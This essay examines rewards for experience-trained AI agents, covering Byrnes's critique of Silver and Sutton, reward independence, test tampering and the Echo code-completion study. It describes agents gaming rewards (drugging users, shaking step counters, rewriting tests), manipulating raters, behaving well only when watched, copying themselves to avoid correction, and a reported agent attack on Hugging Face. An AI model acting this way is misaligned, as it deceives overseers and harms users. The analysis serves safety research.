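A low resting heart rate is a useful sign of fitness because exercise usually lowers it. But beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and some heart conditions, lower it without making anyone fitter. An assistant that had learned only from a reward for lowering the user's resting heart rate would have no reason to prefer walks to the drug. The user might not complain either, because their watch would show a good reading.

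The developers could remove the drug's advantage by adding another measurement, such as how fast the user can run a mile, but they would have to anticipate the problem or notice it afterwards. In this example, the correction that fixed the first problem also made the drug the best choice.

### Does feedback solve the alignment problem?

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align AI systems with their designers' intentions, thinks the proposal would fail badly. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) gives several ways to game the fitness reward. An agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

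He doesn't think the second level helps. As he understands the proposal, the system uses the user's feedback to choose among many possible reward functions. If a powerful agent could exploit every one of them, it doesn't matter which one the system chooses. If the feedback itself is the reward, the agent can get more reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good ratings.

Byrnes accepts that developers can fix problems like these today by training an agent, seeing what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like the result. He argues that this will stop working once agents can plan well enough to expect the correction. For an agent that is trying to maximise its step count, a developer who might change the reward is an obstacle. The agent could behave well while the developer is watching, or copy itself to another computer, and correcting the reward afterwards would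 be too late.

He also thinks that moving away from human data removes a safeguard. A language model learns to imitate people, most of whom are reasonably kind, so it picks up some of their habits. An agent that learns mostly from heart rates and exam results has no such examples to imitate. Silver and Sutton themselves say that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret.

Their essay, which came out before Byrnes's criticism, partly answers it. An agent that learns from experience could notice that people are worried or upset and change its behaviour. Its reward could also change, so that a system told to make paperclips would get a different goal long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They concede that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect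 alignment".

The disagreement is mainly about whether correction will always come in time. Somebody must notice the harm while it can still be undone, and the agent must not be able to prevent the correction. A paint shaker in the living room meets both conditions, since the user will see it and can unplug it. With the heart drug, people may not notice the harm until it is too late to undo. An agent that hides its plans fails both conditions, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how their method would deal with it.

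However, Byrnes hasn't shown that every possible reward function would lead to disaster. He gives examples and says he could find a flaw in any other that someone wrote down. He also describes the system as choosing weights for a fixed list of measurements, and admits this may not be what Silver and Sutton mean. Their network could take in much more, including the user's words. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says he expects these failures to return because developers write reward functions in code and not in ordinary language. But a language model can already read a written goal and score an attempt against it, as Gemini did for SIMA 2. Scoring attempts this way would easily rule out the paint shaker, though it would also replace a measurement with a model's judgement, which has its own weaknesses.

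### How independent is the reward?

Yang and colleagues warn that a reward becomes easier to exploit the less it rests on independent evidence. A reward can lack independence in two ways. It may repeat the policy's own mistakes, or the policy may be able to influence it:

| Source of reward | Example | Can it share the policy's mistakes? | How can the policy influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A proof checker | Hardly ever, though people may give it the wrong statement to check | Through a bug, or by editing the checker |
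| Measured outcome | Heart rate, exam results | No, but it may measure the wrong thing | By changing the measurement without the result |
| Human judgement | A doctor rates the advice | Sometimes, because the policy learned from people | By persuading or flattering the rater |
| Model judge | One language model scores another | Often, especially if the two are closely related | With wording that the judge tends to favour |
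| Self-agreement | The most common of ten answers is marked right | Always | By becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate |

A judge that shares a policy's misconceptions can reward more wrong answers than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers and 30 are wrong. A judge that catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause, will miss six. A second judge shares the misconception that caused 15 of the errors, so it approves all 15. If it catches 80% of the other errors, it misses three more, and 18 wrong answers earn a reward. Training then strengthens the misconception, and the judge can't detect the problem.

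Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list other problems with model judges. These judges tend to rate their own writing higher, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. Developers can address the order effect by showing each pair in both orders. A learned reward model's score can also change a lot after a small change in wording. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, so the scores become less reliable. This is one reason why answers get worse when training continues too far against a preference model's scores.

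Measured outcomes have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A step counter's reading doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so it can't share a misconception with the agent, but anyone who can reach the counter can raise the count by shaking it. Measurements are most useful when the agent has no practical way to affect them except by doing the job. For example, students' exam scores are a good reward for a tutor if someone else sets the exam, keeps it secret and supervises it. If the tutor can see the questions beforehand, it can raise the scores by teaching only those questions.

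Yang and colleagues also describe five levels, ranked by how much people still have to do while the system learns. At L0, people judge each attempt. At L1, they build something reusable, such as a reward model, that applies their judgement to new attempts. At L2, the reward no longer relies mainly on human judgement. At L3, the system also produces its own tasks and environments. At L4, which is still an ideal, the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together.

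The ladder measures how much work people have to do, not how good the reward is. A reward can come from running a program or from a vote among the model's own answers. Neither needs human judgement, but only running the program can show that all the answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the feedback and the practice tasks separately from the policy. A rising score is little evidence that the policy has improved if the scorer has been getting worse at the same time.

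### What happens when an agent can reach the scorer?

Even a good verifier fails if the agent can tamper with it. Byrnes gives the example of a coding agent that is rewarded for passing a set of tests. It can earn the full reward by fixing the program or by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Replacing the tests is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

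Reinforcement learning can make a rare form of cheating common, particularly on hard problems. Suppose an agent tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts and is always rewarded for it. On a problem it solves honestly half the time, only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. On a problem it solves honestly once in 200 attempts, two thirds of them are. GRPO strengthens this effect because it gives rare successes extra weight, whether they were honest or not. The agent therefore learns most about cheating from the problems it can't yet solve, which are the ones it would need to solve to go beyond what people can do.

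Developers can keep the tests on a separate computer, check for changes to them, and use other tests that the agent never sees. In a comment on his post, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon correct this kind of dishonesty in models such as OpenAI's o3 without new ideas. His prediction was probably too optimistic. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

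### Learning from what users change

An agent could also learn without a score, from what people do with its work. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Echo* with a tool that suggests code as programmers type. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, used it every day and made an average of 273 requests each.

When the tool suggests code, the programmer may accept it, edit it or write something else. Echo records the code just before and after the gap where the suggestion goes, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats whatever is then in the gap as the right answer for that request. A language model cuts this answer to a sensible length for a suggestion, and another check removes faulty code and passwords. The researchers then train the tool's model, which has about 7 billion weights, to produce the final code straight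 away.

Over five months, as the researchers improved this process, programmers went from accepting 25.7% of suggestions to accepting 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model trained without Echo, so the new model had learned more than the habits of one company's programmers.

A higher acceptance rate can also come from making fewer suggestions, and Echo deliberately trains the model to suggest nothing in some situations. The share of all code that came from the tool rose much less than the acceptance rate, from 35.2% to 38.3%. If accepted suggestions were about as long as rejected ones, the tool offered roughly a fifth less code for each line that people wrote. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which is also useful because each bad suggestion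 interrupts their work.

Echo learns from both experience and human data, although Dong and colleagues present it as replacing static human data with experience. Its data comes from real use and changes as the tool changes, but the model learns by imitating code that a person wrote or approved, without any reward. Some of this code exists nowhere on the internet, so Echo can teach the model things its original training left out, though it can't directly teach a better solution than the programmers settled for.

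The final code isn't always right, either. Dong and colleagues note that programmers under pressure sometimes leave a quick fix in place. Echo records the final code as soon as the programmer moves to another part of the file, which may be weeks before anyone finds a bug in it. Checking whether the code still works a month later would give a better-grounded reward, but the reward would come late, and other people might have changed the surrounding code by then.
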